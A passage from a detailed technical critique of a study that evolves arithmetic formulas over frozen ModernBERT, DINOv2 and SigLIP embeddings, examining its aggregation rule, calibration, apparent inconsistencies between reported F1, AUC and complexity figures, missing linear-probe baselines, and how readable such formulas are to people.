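The embedding study departs from this algorithm at the point where the groups come together. Khorshidi and colleagues mix the groups' probabilities in their account of the algorithm, but the embedding study adds their logits before a single softmax. With V groups, and f_c(v) as the formula for class c over group v,

z_c = f_c(1) + f_c(2) + … + f_c(V)

The two rules can give different labels. Suppose three groups score a film review, and each gives a positive-minus-negative logit gap.

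| | Logit gap | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Group 2 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| Group 3 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| Probabilities mixed equally | | 0.40 |
| Logits added | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Mixing gives "negative" because two of the three groups lean negative, while adding gives "positive" because the first group's high confidence outweighs the other two.

The claim that each class has one closed formula depends on which rule the researchers used. If they added logits, the groups' formulas for a class join into one longer arithmetic formula. If they mixed probabilities, each group needs its own softmax, which contains the formulas for all the classes. The probability of a single newsgroup topic would then involve 60 formulas, 20 for each of the three groups. One could still write that probability as an equation, but no arithmetic formula would serve as the topic's logit.

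Khorshidi and colleagues write out the sum and print one formula per class, so they are probably adding logits. But they refer readers to the algorithm's paper for the details, and they reuse its settings for ensemble fitness without saying what replaced the COBYLA step.

The printed formulas don't settle the matter. The first of the ten digit formulas for MNIST is

d618 + d303 − (d12 × d901) ÷ (d618 + d303 − 1.73)

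The fraction combines all four coordinates and cannot be rewritten as a sum of terms that each use different coordinates, so if the groups are disjoint, all four must belong to the same group. The other nine formulas combine d618 with their own coordinates in the same way. All 17 coordinates in the ten formulas would therefore have to come from one group, and the other three groups would contribute nothing.

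The formula also has a single constant and no visible weights, whereas the algorithm's paper describes ten fitted weights and a constant for each class in each group. Some of the other formulas can't be run as printed. Two for 20 Newsgroups use d778 and d831, although ModernBERT's embedding ends at d768, and two for CIFAR-10 use coordinates above d1024, where DINOv2's ends. The reported scores on those two data sets therefore didn't come from exactly the printed formulas.

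### Double counting and temperature

Adding logits also assumes that the groups offer separate evidence and that the classes are equally common to begin with. If two groups each give "positive" a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, adding their logits multiplies the odds to give 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But if both groups picked up on the same word in the review, the probability should have stayed at 0.8.

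*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) explains that, in general, multiplying experts' probabilities with full weight treats the experts as conditionally independent, meaning that once the true class is known, one expert's opinion gives no further information about another's. The algorithm's own paper describes its groups as conditionally independent, but Khorshidi and colleagues show in the paper on dividing features that this is unlikely to hold. If every group preserves all the information in the embedding, the groups can be independent given the class only if the embedding contains no more information than the label. For sentiment, that would be at most one bit, which is only enough to separate positive from negative.

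Averaging classifiers' outputs is safer than adding them. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that if several classifiers' probabilities or logits are averaged, the resulting log-probability of the correct class is at least the average of the classifiers' individual log-probabilities for that class, for any input. A sum has no such guarantee. If the correct answer in the example is "negative", each group alone has a loss of 1.61, but the sum has a loss of 2.83.

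The formulas could evolve to compensate, since selection by ensemble fitness would favour smaller logits if the total were too confident. Selection by isolated fitness favours larger logits, because each group's predictions have to be confident enough on their own.

Temperature scaling corrects what overconfidence remains. Once the formulas are final, Khorshidi and colleagues divide every logit by one number T before the softmax:

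p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hinton and colleagues also divide logits by T, but they do it to soften a teacher's probabilities for a student to copy. Here, the researchers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy against the true labels of the validation inputs, then apply it unchanged to the test inputs. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With logits of 1.1 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", a T of 1.85 lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.67 to 0.59. The top class can't change, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order.

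The fitted temperatures run from 1.10 for SST-2 to 1.85 for 20 Newsgroups, so the raw formulas were overconfident on all five data sets. Double counting would produce this, but classifiers can be overconfident for many other reasons. Any double counting can't have been extreme, because if four groups had each supplied the same well-calibrated logits, the right temperature would have been 4.

### A new classifier

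The pipeline uses true labels at every stage that involves fitting or choosing: the division into groups, the gradient-fitted weights, both kinds of fitness, the choice among the 30 runs and the temperature. It uses no other classifier's outputs, so the formulas are a new classifier trained on frozen embeddings and do not copy the logits of an existing one. Khorshidi and colleagues describe no trained classification head (a scoring step on top of the encoders, such as a linear probe), either as a target for the formulas or as a comparison.

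Four of the five data sets had no ready-made classifier to copy, because ModernBERT and DINOv2 are general-purpose encoders with no scoring step for film reviews, newsgroup posts, digits or CIFAR-10 objects. SigLIP has its own matching score, which could have served as a teacher for the captions, but the search did not use it.

A copying experiment would need only one more stage, in which the researchers could train a linear probe on the same embeddings, record its logits for every training input, and evolve formulas to match those logits instead of the labels. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, does this for a different kind of network, which combines probability forecasts from 15 language models. He fits formulas to the network's predictions on 196 questions and uses the true outcomes only to score the results. Gu (2026) comes closer to the embedding setting by using formulas over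 learned variables to model the decision boundary of a trained particle-jet classifier.

The lack of a teacher does not matter to someone who wants to use the formulas as the classifier, because there is no other model they need to match. It does matter for Khorshidi and colleagues' conclusion that simple arithmetic can "approximate the decision geometry with high fidelity", because nobody can measure the formulas' fidelity until someone trains a teacher for them.

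## Results on five text and image benchmarks

The embedding study has no teacher, so it can only score its formulas against the true labels. Most of the scores are high, and one is better than the encoder's developers got by retraining the whole network. Some scores conflict with each other, and the study has no other classifier to compare them with.

### The five tasks

The three simplest tasks are recognising sentiment (SST-2), digits (MNIST) and objects (CIFAR-10). In 20 Newsgroups, the task is to identify which of 20 internet discussion groups a post comes from, and the test posts are all later than the training posts. Khorshidi and colleagues use a copy from Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets and models. This copy omits headers, signatures and quoted text. The developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, warn that including them can make the task "too easy", so scores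 on the stripped posts aren't comparable with scores on full ones.

For the caption task, Khorshidi and colleagues build 50,000 image-caption test pairs from 5,000 photographs in MS COCO, a collection of captioned images. For each correct caption, they add a wrong one that is meant to be hard to reject, so half of the pairs match.

### Thirty runs and one chosen model

The main score is macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's inputs that it finds. F1 combines the two:

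F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the classes. It is almost equal to accuracy if the classes are about the same size and errors are rare.

| Data set | Test inputs | Mean F1 over 30 runs | F1 of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.950 ± 0.008 | 0.979 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 | 0.776 ± 0.006 | 0.810 |
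| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.982 ± 0.004 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.973 ± 0.007 | 0.991 |
| COCO captions | 50,000 | 0.973 ± 0.006 | 0.991 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals for the mean, and individual runs vary much more. On SST-2, an interval of ±0.008 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.021.

Khorshidi and colleagues choose a model by finding the run with the best F1 on the validation data, then taking the run with the smallest formulas among those within one standard error of it. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √30, so the band is narrow and the rule comes close to picking the best of 30 runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 30 lies about two standard deviations above the average. The chosen models score between 0.8 and 2.1 standard deviations above the average on the test data, which is unsurprising given how they were chosen.

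Selecting on validation data is legitimate, but one column shows what to expect from a single run of the search, and the other shows the result of selecting from 30 runs. On SST-2, these F1 scores are about 0.95 and 0.979. The study's abstract mixes the two kinds of score. Its figure of about 0.99 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the captions comes from the selected models, while its figure of about 0.95 for SST-2 matches the 30-run mean.

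### Calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Khorshidi and colleagues sort the test predictions into 20 bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class. With n_b of the n predictions in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

For example, a bin with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.88 has a gap of 0.04. The next table gives the chosen models' results before and after temperature scaling, with the fitted temperature T.

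| Data set | T | ECE before | ECE after | Log-loss before | Log-loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.10 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.85 | 0.058 | 0.014 | 0.620 | 0.588 |
| MNIST | 1.20 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.123 | 0.115 |
| COCO captions | 1.15 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.103 | 0.101 |

ECE falls by 58% to 76%, but log-loss, the cross-entropy that the search minimises, falls by only 2% to 7%. On these figures, the scaled probabilities are accurate enough on average to use as they are, even for 20 Newsgroups, where the formulas misclassify about one post in five.

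The MNIST figures, however, are hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.991. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the overconfidence in a bin cannot exceed the bin's error rate. The chosen MNIST model is wrong on about 0.9% of the digits, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.009 of its ECE of 0.029. At least 0.020 must come from bins where confidence is below accuracy. Mean confidence across all bins must therefore be at least 0.011 below accuracy.

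A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, so it would widen that gap. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it should have ended up above 0.011, but the reported value is 0.010. Rounding could explain this difference only if a temperature of 1.20 barely changed the confidences. CIFAR-10 and the captions have a milder form of this problem. Their raw ECEs also imply that the formulas are underconfident on average, although temperatures above 1 normally indicate overconfidence.

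### An AUC that is too low for its F1

The caption results conflict more clearly. A ROC curve plots the share of matching pairs a classifier accepts against the share of mismatched pairs it accepts, at every threshold on its score. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random mismatched one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

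Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction a of the matching pairs and rejects a fraction b of the mismatched ones. A random matching pair is then above the threshold with probability a, and a random mismatched pair is below it with probability b. Whenever both are true, the matching pair has the higher score. The draws are independent, so

AUC ≥ a × b

With equal classes and an F1 of 0.991, a and b could both be 0.991, and the AUC would then be at least 0.982. This bound is almost the same however the errors are distributed. For example, if all the errors are wrongly accepted pairs, a is 1 and b is 0.982, which gives the same bound. Khorshidi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.933, which is below it.

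| Result | F1 | Lowest possible AUC | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, chosen model | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.933 |
| Captions, mean of 30 runs | 0.973 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| SST-2, chosen model | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| SST-2, mean of 30 runs | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

The SST-2 bounds assume that the two classes are about equally common in the test set. Both chosen models violate the bound, with a higher F1 but a lower AUC than the average run. The 30-run mean for captions barely satisfies the bound, since nearly every misclassified pair would have to be ranked on the wrong side of nearly every pair of the other kind.

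The bound holds only if the F1 and the AUC use the same score, and perhaps they don't. The predicted label depends on the gap between the logits for "match" and "no match". If the researchers computed the AUC from the "match" logit alone, correctly labelled pairs could still be ranked in the wrong order. For example, a matching pair with logits of 5 for "match" and 3 for "no match" gets the right label, and so does a mismatched pair with logits of 7 and 9. But the "match" logit ranks the mismatched pair higher.

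The two figures could also come from different runs or different data, or one could be a mistake. Temperature scaling can't be the cause, because it doesn't change the order of the pairs. Computing the AUC from predicted labels instead of scores can't be the cause either, because that would give at least 0.991. Khorshidi and colleagues do not mention the discrepancy.

If the AUC of 0.933 is right and uses the same score as the labels, the F1 for captions can be at most about 0.966. An F1 a few points lower would also remove the conflict in the calibration figures. That makes the F1 scores of the chosen models the first thing to recheck, though it doesn't prove them wrong. (For MNIST and CIFAR-10 there is no strict bound of this kind, because with ten classes the label depends on which class wins rather than on a fixed threshold. Their AUCs of 0.964 and 0.959 still look low beside an F1 of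 0.991.)

### Missing comparisons

Khorshidi and colleagues do not report a linear probe on the same embeddings, which would show how much of the accuracy requires multiplication and division. If a weighted sum of the coordinates does as well as the formulas, the encoder has already separated the classes and the genetic search has added little.

They report no sparse linear probe either, which is a weighted sum restricted to a few coordinates. This is the closest competitor because it is also a short formula. The chosen SST-2 formulas use 31 of the 768 coordinates, and a sparse probe with the same number would need only 31 weights and a constant per class. Fitting one takes far less computation than 30 runs of a genetic search.

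Other researchers' results can stand in for the ordinary linear probe, with some differences in set-up.

#### SST-2

Warner and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT on SST-2, adjusting the encoder's own weights for the task. The base model reached 96.0% on the 872 validation sentences, and the large model reached 97.1%. The embedding study uses the base model with its weights frozen.

Linear probes on frozen encoders do much worse. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy for a probe on the larger ModernBERT. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) reports accuracies from 77.4% to 91.3% for eleven other frozen encoders, with probes fitted to 4,000 sentences. The most accurate of these encoders has 4 billion parameters, compared with 149 million for ModernBERT-base.

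| Classifier | Encoder | SST-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | ModernBERT-large, frozen | 86.7% |
| Formulas, mean of 30 runs | ModernBERT-base, frozen | F1 of 0.950 |
| Fine-tuned network | ModernBERT-base | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned network | ModernBERT-large | 97.1% |
| Formulas, chosen model | ModernBERT-base, frozen | F1 of 0.979 |

The chosen formulas thus appear to beat both fine-tuned networks, using 31 numbers from the smaller encoder, which was never trained on the task. If F1 is close to accuracy here, the formulas misclassify about 38 of the 1,821 test sentences, compared with 73 for the fine-tuned base model and 242 for the linear probe.

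The comparison isn't exact. Dervishi and colleagues average the final layer over all the tokens, while Khorshidi and colleagues use the list for the opening marker. Formulas can also multiply coordinates together, which a linear probe can't do. But neither difference is likely to account for ten points. The final layer may not be the best one to use. When Dervishi and colleagues probed a BERT model with 239 million parameters, the average score over eight language tasks was 67.4 at the last layer and 70.2 three layers earlier. They suspect that the last layers specialise in predicting missing words, the task such encoders are trained on.

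A classifier can nevertheless classify sentiment very accurately with a frozen encoder if it uses enough of the encoder's output. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) reached 95.1% on SST-2 with 8,192 labelled training sentences and a frozen RoBERTa-large, an older encoder, while fine-tuning the same encoder gave 94.2%. They compute the classifier's weights exactly with classical statistical methods instead of gradient descent. For each text, though, their system runs the encoder 17 times, once on the plain text and 16 times with the text inside a fill-in-the-blank sentence such as "It was ___". The classifier then uses 216 lists of 1,024 numbers from the top 12 layers. An ordinary linear probe on the last layer was 3.7 points less accurate than their system on average over their 11 development data sets. So the information is probably somewhere in a frozen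 encoder, but it is much less certain that 31 coordinates of one list contain enough of it for an F1 of 0.979.

The origin of the SST-2 test labels is also unclear. SST-2 is part of GLUE, a collection of language tasks whose organisers withhold the test labels, so Moghadasi tests on the validation sentences instead. Khorshidi and colleagues report scores on the 1,821 test sentences, and calculating AUC or ECE requires a label for each one. The repository they cite can't have supplied these labels, since Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "glue-sst2"* lists only the 872 validation sentences. They may have used the original Stanford collection, which is GLUE's source for the sentences and includes test labels. If the scores came from the validation sentences instead, they would be too favourable, because the researchers used those sentences to choose the model and fit the temperature.

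#### CIFAR-10

*DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the encoder, provides a close comparison for CIFAR-10. It reports 99.3% accuracy for a linear probe, a logistic regression fitted to the frozen features of the same size of model that the embedding study uses. The chosen formulas have an F1 of 0.991, so they make about 90 errors on 10,000 images, compared with about 70 for the probe. A difference this small could be chance. The average run makes about 270 errors, nearly four times as many as the probe.

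Linear probes on other recent image encoders do about as well. *DINOv3* (2025) lists results for several, from 98.6% to 99.5%. A weighted sum of the coordinates can separate almost all the images in this benchmark, so the formulas' high score is mainly evidence about the encoder. The formulas do use far fewer coordinates than the probe (76 of 1,024). We don't know whether a sparse linear probe with 76 coordinates would do equally well, and that comparison would be the most informative test of the genetic search.

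### Replications and later work

No independent replication of the embedding study appears to have been published by December 2026. Khorshidi and colleagues say they release configuration details and the scripts for their figures and tables, but they don't link to any code. The printed formulas for 20 Newsgroups and CIFAR-10 can't replace the code because they contain coordinates that don't exist.

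The MNIST formulas are easy to test because they are short, they use only coordinates that DINOv2 has, and the paper prints all ten. Anyone could compute embeddings for the MNIST images, standardise them with the training means and standard deviations, and count how many of the 10,000 test digits are classified correctly using the formulas. A result near 99% would confirm both the score and the printed equations. A much lower result would suggest that the printed formulas omit something the classifier used, such as fitted weights.

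Several related classifiers from 2026 leave the question open. Uddin and colleagues call their text classifier "closed-form", meaning that an exact calculation gives its weights, but the result is a large statistical model rather than an equation a person could read. *ECSEL* (2026) builds classifiers from signomial equations, which are sums of terms that multiply powers of the inputs.

*Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses genetic programming to recognise a checkerboard pattern of magnetic spins on a small grid. Although the search could use sines, exponentials and logarithms, it settled on a plain sum:

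f = 0.64 × (sum of eight products of diagonally neighbouring spins) − 2.44

If each spin is +1 or −1, diagonal neighbours on a perfect checkerboard are equal, so all eight products are 1 and f is 2.68. If the spins are random, the products average zero and f averages −2.44. Physicists already use this sum, apart from the constant, to measure checkerboard order. The example shows that genetic programming can find a compact and meaningful classifier when each input is a known physical quantity rather than an embedding coordinate.

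### Which benchmark could test fidelity

If someone trained a teacher, some of the five benchmarks would test fidelity much better than others. If the CIFAR-10 teacher were the linear probe with 99.3% accuracy, formulas with 99.1% accuracy would have to agree with it on between 98.4% and 99.8% of the images, even if nobody had fitted them to its outputs. The teacher would make only about 70 errors, leaving few cases to test whether the formulas copy its mistakes. A useful comparison would have to use logits rather than labels.

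Label agreement could vary much more on 20 Newsgroups. If the teacher and the formulas both had an accuracy of 81%, they could agree on anywhere from 62% to 100% of the posts, and the teacher would make about 1,400 errors that the formulas might or might not reproduce. 20 Newsgroups, where the formulas score lowest, would therefore be the most informative benchmark for testing label agreement.

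## How large the formulas are and whether people can read them

A formula can copy a network perfectly and still explain nothing to a person who can't read it. Researchers usually judge readability by size, because a program can calculate it for every candidate formula during a search. There are several ways to measure size. Khorshidi and colleagues define one, but the sizes they report for their formulas don't match it.

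### Five measures of size

These two formulas have the same number of nodes:

A = (d1 + d2) × (d1 − 3)

B = d1 × (d1 × (d1 − 3))

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 17 | 19 |
| Depth | 2 | 3 |
| Number of variables | 2 | 1 |
| Polynomial degree | 2 | 3 |

The sum of subtree sizes counts each node together with everything below it, then adds up the counts. In A, the whole tree has seven nodes, each bracket has three and each of the four leaves has one, so the sum is 7 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 17. B scores higher because its operations are nested, and a deeply nested node belongs to many subtrees. Depth is the number of steps from the top of the tree to the furthest leaf. Polynomial degree is the highest total power after multiplying out the brackets. It is 2 in A, from d1² and d1 × d2, and 3 in B, from d1³.

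A formula with k arithmetic operators always has k + 1 leaves and 2k + 1 nodes, but its sum of subtree sizes depends on its shape. The sum is largest, at k² + 3k + 1, when every operator sits directly inside the previous one, as in B. With 50 operators, the node count is 101 and the largest sum is 2,651.

A plain node count treats an addition and a sine as equally hard to read. PySR lets users give operators different weights. In the package Tan and colleagues built on PySR, a sine or an exponential counts as three nodes by default.

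### Choosing one formula

A search returns many formulas, so a researcher needs a rule for trading accuracy against size. Khorshidi and colleagues use the one-standard-error rule, choosing the least complex run whose validation F1 is within one standard error of the best. They break ties by choosing the run with shallower formulas, then the one whose formulas use fewer coordinates.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.021, roughly the spread of their SST-2 test scores, and the runs include these three.

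| Run | Validation F1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 0.960 | 900 |

With 30 runs, the standard error is 0.021 / √30, or 0.004, so the cut-off is 0.966 and the rule picks run 2. It rejects run 3, which is 14 times smaller, because of a gap of 0.007, or about six of the 872 validation sentences. The margin shrinks as the number of runs grows and would be half as wide with 120 runs, so a longer search gives the rule less room to choose a simpler formula. On 20 Newsgroups, the rule chose a model with a complexity of 28,915, above the average run's 25,137.

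PySR's default rule works on a single Pareto front. It compares each formula with the next simpler one and calculates how far the logarithm of the error falls per added node:

score = −log(error / error of the simpler formula) / (number of added nodes)

The formula with the highest score is chosen. In the toy problem from the introduction, the seven-node formula had an error of zero and therefore an infinite score. The choice is harder when the targets are noisy. Suppose noise raises that formula's error to 0.05 and the other errors stay the same.

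| Nodes | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | 5.25 | none |
| 3 | d1 × d2 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 2 × d1 × d2 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 2 × d1 × d2 + 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

PySR would now choose the five-node formula and miss the constant. If the noise left an error of only 0.01, the seven-node formula would score 1.61 and PySR would choose it instead.

The score can also favour a formula that is longer than a reader would want. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, gave to arithmetic problems. For multiplying two three-digit numbers, x0 × x1 was on the Pareto front, but the score selected

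x1 × (x0 + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 × sin(x0)))

This is multiplication with a correction that is usually tiny compared with x0. The same thing happened with addition and Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gets these tasks mostly right but makes some systematic errors. If so, the long formula copies the model more accurately, but a reader can see what the model is doing more quickly from the short one, and no scoring rule can determine which a researcher needs.

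### Sizes on the five benchmarks

Khorshidi and colleagues define complexity as the total number of nodes across the class formulas. They also list how many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions the chosen formulas contain. With one formula per class and k operators in total, the node count should be 2k plus the number of classes.

| Data set | Reported complexity | Coordinates used | Operators | Nodes implied by operators |
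|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 12,642 | 31 | 56 | 114 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28,915 | 113 | 869 | 1,758 |
| MNIST | 867 | 17 | 60 | 130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,331 | 76 | 653 | 1,316 |
| COCO captions | 46,881 | 34 | 219 | 440 |

For CIFAR-10, the 653 operators in ten formulas imply 663 leaves and 1,316 nodes in total. The reported complexity is 34 times that total, so it can't be a plain node count. For SST-2 and the captions, the reported complexity is more than 100 times the node count.

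Whether the formulas are compact depends on whether the reported complexities count nodes or operators. One can also write a linear probe as a formula tree. With n coordinates, the tree has n multiplications, n additions and 2n + 1 leaves, or 4n + 1 nodes per class. For CIFAR-10, that is 40,970 nodes over the ten classes. If the reported complexities were node counts, the CIFAR-10 formulas would be larger than the full linear probe they are supposed to improve on. The SST-2 formulas would be twice as large as their 6,146-node probe, and the caption formulas five times as large as their 9,218-node probe. By operator count, all five sets of formulas are far smaller than the corresponding probes.

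Summing subtree sizes doesn't produce the reported complexity figures either, although a note under the table of operator counts suggests this method by describing complexity as the sum of nodes "with subtree accounting". The two SST-2 formulas have 56 operators between them. Even if all 56 were in one formula, each nested directly inside the previous one, the sum would be about 3,300, and the reported figure is nearly four times that. The MNIST formulas can be checked exactly, because the paper prints all ten and their operators match the listed totals. Each has six operators nested one inside another, so its subtree sizes add up to 6² + 3 × 6 + 1 = 55. The total for the ten formulas is therefore 550, but the reported figure is 867.

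The paper's tables are also inconsistent. One lists the median complexity per formula. With two formulas, the median equals the mean, so doubling it gives totals of 2,014 for SST-2 and 7,806 for the captions, about a sixth of the totals in the other table.

The larger totals could instead describe the trees before Khorshidi and colleagues simplified them algebraically. For SST-2, four populations of ten trees would give 40 trees averaging 316 nodes each, which the depth limit allows. Simplification would then have removed 99% of the nodes, a surprisingly large reduction for algebra alone. The paper is inconsistent about which trees were counted. According to its methods section, the counts use the unsimplified trees unless noted otherwise, but according to its appendix, every analysis uses the simplified ones.

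### Depth and exponents

The formulas' depths also don't match the search that Khorshidi and colleagues describe. That search limits trees to a depth of 10, but the final formulas have a median depth of 27 for both SST-2 and CIFAR-10, and 33 for the captions.

Joining trees into one formula adds depth. In the algorithm's original description, a class score is a weighted sum of ten trees plus a constant. Multiplying a tree by its weight adds one level, and adding the 11 terms one after another adds at most ten. Summing the scores of CIFAR-10's five groups adds at most four more. The maximum depth is therefore 10 + 1 + 10 + 4 = 25, still less than the median of 27. For the captions, which have four groups, the maximum is 24. Simplification may have made the formulas deeper, or the search may not have enforced the depth limit on trees as described.

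Khorshidi and colleagues also report very large exponents for the most important coordinates, up to about 111 for CIFAR-10, 91 for 20 Newsgroups and 35 for the captions. A power of 111 would make a formula extremely sensitive to that coordinate, since increasing it from 1 to 1.1 would multiply its 111th power by about 39,000.

These numbers are probably counts of how often each coordinate appears across the ten CIFAR-10 formulas, rather than exponents. The figure's caption describes them as an "expected count", and they match the "selection rates" that Khorshidi and colleagues report for these coordinates. The ten formulas contain about 630 leaves, not counting constants, so counts of 84 and 111 give shares of 13% and 18%, the two ends of the reported range. An exponent of 111 is also unlikely because the formulas contain only the four arithmetic operations. A coordinate would have to appear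 at least 111 times in one formula to reach that power, and the CIFAR-10 formulas average 66 leaves each.

The reported rates can't be the share of formulas in which a coordinate appears, although the paper describes them that way. SST-2 has only two formulas, so that share would be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the rates reported for it are 4% to 10%. Most likely, the "exponents" count how often a coordinate appears in all the formulas together. If so, the actual polynomial degrees are unknown.

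### How well people read formulas

A formula's size matters only as a proxy for how well people can work with it. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested that ability directly with an online survey. They recruited students and staff by emailing research groups and departments at their own institutions, and posted the survey on Twitter and a Reddit mathematics forum. In about 35 days they collected 334 responses with eight answers each, or 2,672 answers in total.

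The questions came from a pool based on 1,000 random formulas with a depth of at most 4. Half of each person's questions tested simulatability, which is whether someone can work out a model's output from its inputs. One example gives the formula

(5 × x1 + 1) / cos(x2 − 3.14)

with x1 = 8 and x2 = 6.28, and asks which of four values is closest to the output. The cosine is very close to −1, so the right choice is −41. Other simulatability questions asked people to pick the graph that matched a formula.

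The remaining questions tested decomposability, or whether someone can understand a model part by part. People had to judge how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays bounded and whether it is always defined. For example, 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) is bounded for x between −1 and 1, but it isn't always defined, because the sine is negative for much of that range.

People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Virgolin and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied the average by the share of correct answers. If 80% of answers about some type of formula were correct and the mean confidence was 0.75, that type would score 60%. They grouped formulas with the same size and mix of operators, dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, and fitted a linear model to the remaining 73 groups:

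readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operators − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operators − 4.5 × consecutive non-arithmetic operators

The non-arithmetic operators in the survey were powers, square roots, sines and cosines. The last term is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another, as in sin(cos(x)).

An extra addition or multiplication adds two nodes, one of them an operator, and lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping a variable in a sine adds only one node but lowers the score by 4.1 points, more than four extra arithmetic operations would. Wrapping that sine in a second one lowers the score by another 8.6 points, again for one node, so a plain node count does not capture most of these differences.

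The model accounted for only about half of the variation between groups (R² = 0.545) in cross-validation, which tests each group with a model fitted to the others. Virgolin and colleagues didn't fit separate models for experts and beginners, because there were too few respondents and their levels of expertise were too uneven. They also combined the two kinds of question into one score, which assumes that both measure readability equally well.

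### What the survey implies for the embedding formulas

Khorshidi and colleagues call their formulas human-readable but report no test with readers. The survey model can roughly estimate what such a test might find. For the embedding formulas, which use only arithmetic, it predicts a readability of 78.9 − 0.9k, where k is the number of operators.

| Data set | Average operators per formula | Average nodes per formula | Predicted readability |
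|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 13 | 73.5 |
| SST-2 | 28 | 57 | 53.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 43 | 88 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65 | 132 | 20.1 |
| COCO captions | 110 | 220 | −19.7 |

Only the MNIST value is near the survey's range. A formula with a depth of 4 and two-input operators has at most 31 nodes, so the other four values are extrapolations. One of them is negative, which is impossible. In their own searches, Virgolin and colleagues capped formulas at 100 nodes, saying that anything longer would "definitely be not interpretable". The average CIFAR-10 and caption formulas exceed that limit even by the smaller of the two possible counts.

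To predict a label by hand, a person also has to evaluate the formulas for every class. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, that means 653 operations on numbers with several decimal places, which would take almost two hours at ten seconds each. An MNIST digit would take ten minutes, which is tedious but possible.

The MNIST formulas are therefore the best case for readability, but even they are easy to misread. The first one is

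d618 + d303 − (d12 × d901) / (d618 + d303 − 1.73)

It seems to show that a high value of d618 makes the first digit class more likely. But all ten formulas start with the same d618, and a term that every logit shares cancels in the softmax, so a reader could cross it out without affecting a single prediction. (In many of the formulas, including this one, d618 also appears further along, and there it does matter.)

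The fraction is harder to interpret because its denominator can come close to zero. If d12 and d901 are both 1, the logit is 35 when d618 + d303 is 1.70 and −32 when it is 1.76. A sum near 1.73 is not unusual for two standardised coordinates. Someone could calculate the output correctly for a dozen images without noticing this jump, so it is useful to ask about bounds, as Virgolin and colleagues did, as well as about single outputs.

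Virgolin and colleagues also used their readability model in genetic programming, where it replaced the node count as the measure traded off against error. They compared the two versions on 13 regression problems, with 50 runs of each. At the same level of trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the formulas found with the readability model were either significantly more accurate or equally accurate. Virgolin and colleagues call these formulas "arguably more interpretable", though a second survey could have supported a stronger claim.

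*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, a later paper by several of the same researchers (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues), combines genetic programming with human feedback during the search. The researchers reason that a formula may be interpretable if its building blocks are. In an embedding formula, the building blocks include the coordinates, and a reader can't tell from a coordinate's number what it stands for.

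### Short formulas that remain opaque

Nobody can follow a formula with hundreds of operations, so low complexity is necessary for understanding. But it isn't sufficient, even when the inputs have ordinary names. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLM-FE*, use genetic programming to find formulas in tables of data and then ask a language model to turn them into meaningful features. One of their data sets comes from a competition about a fictional spaceship, in which the task is to predict which passengers an accident transported to another dimension. For this data set the search found

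tan(−0.607 − tan(age))

The formula has only five nodes, and anyone with a calculator can compute its output. But Cheng and colleagues call the nested tangents "deeply opaque", because there is no apparent reason for the tangent of a tangent of someone's age to predict anything.

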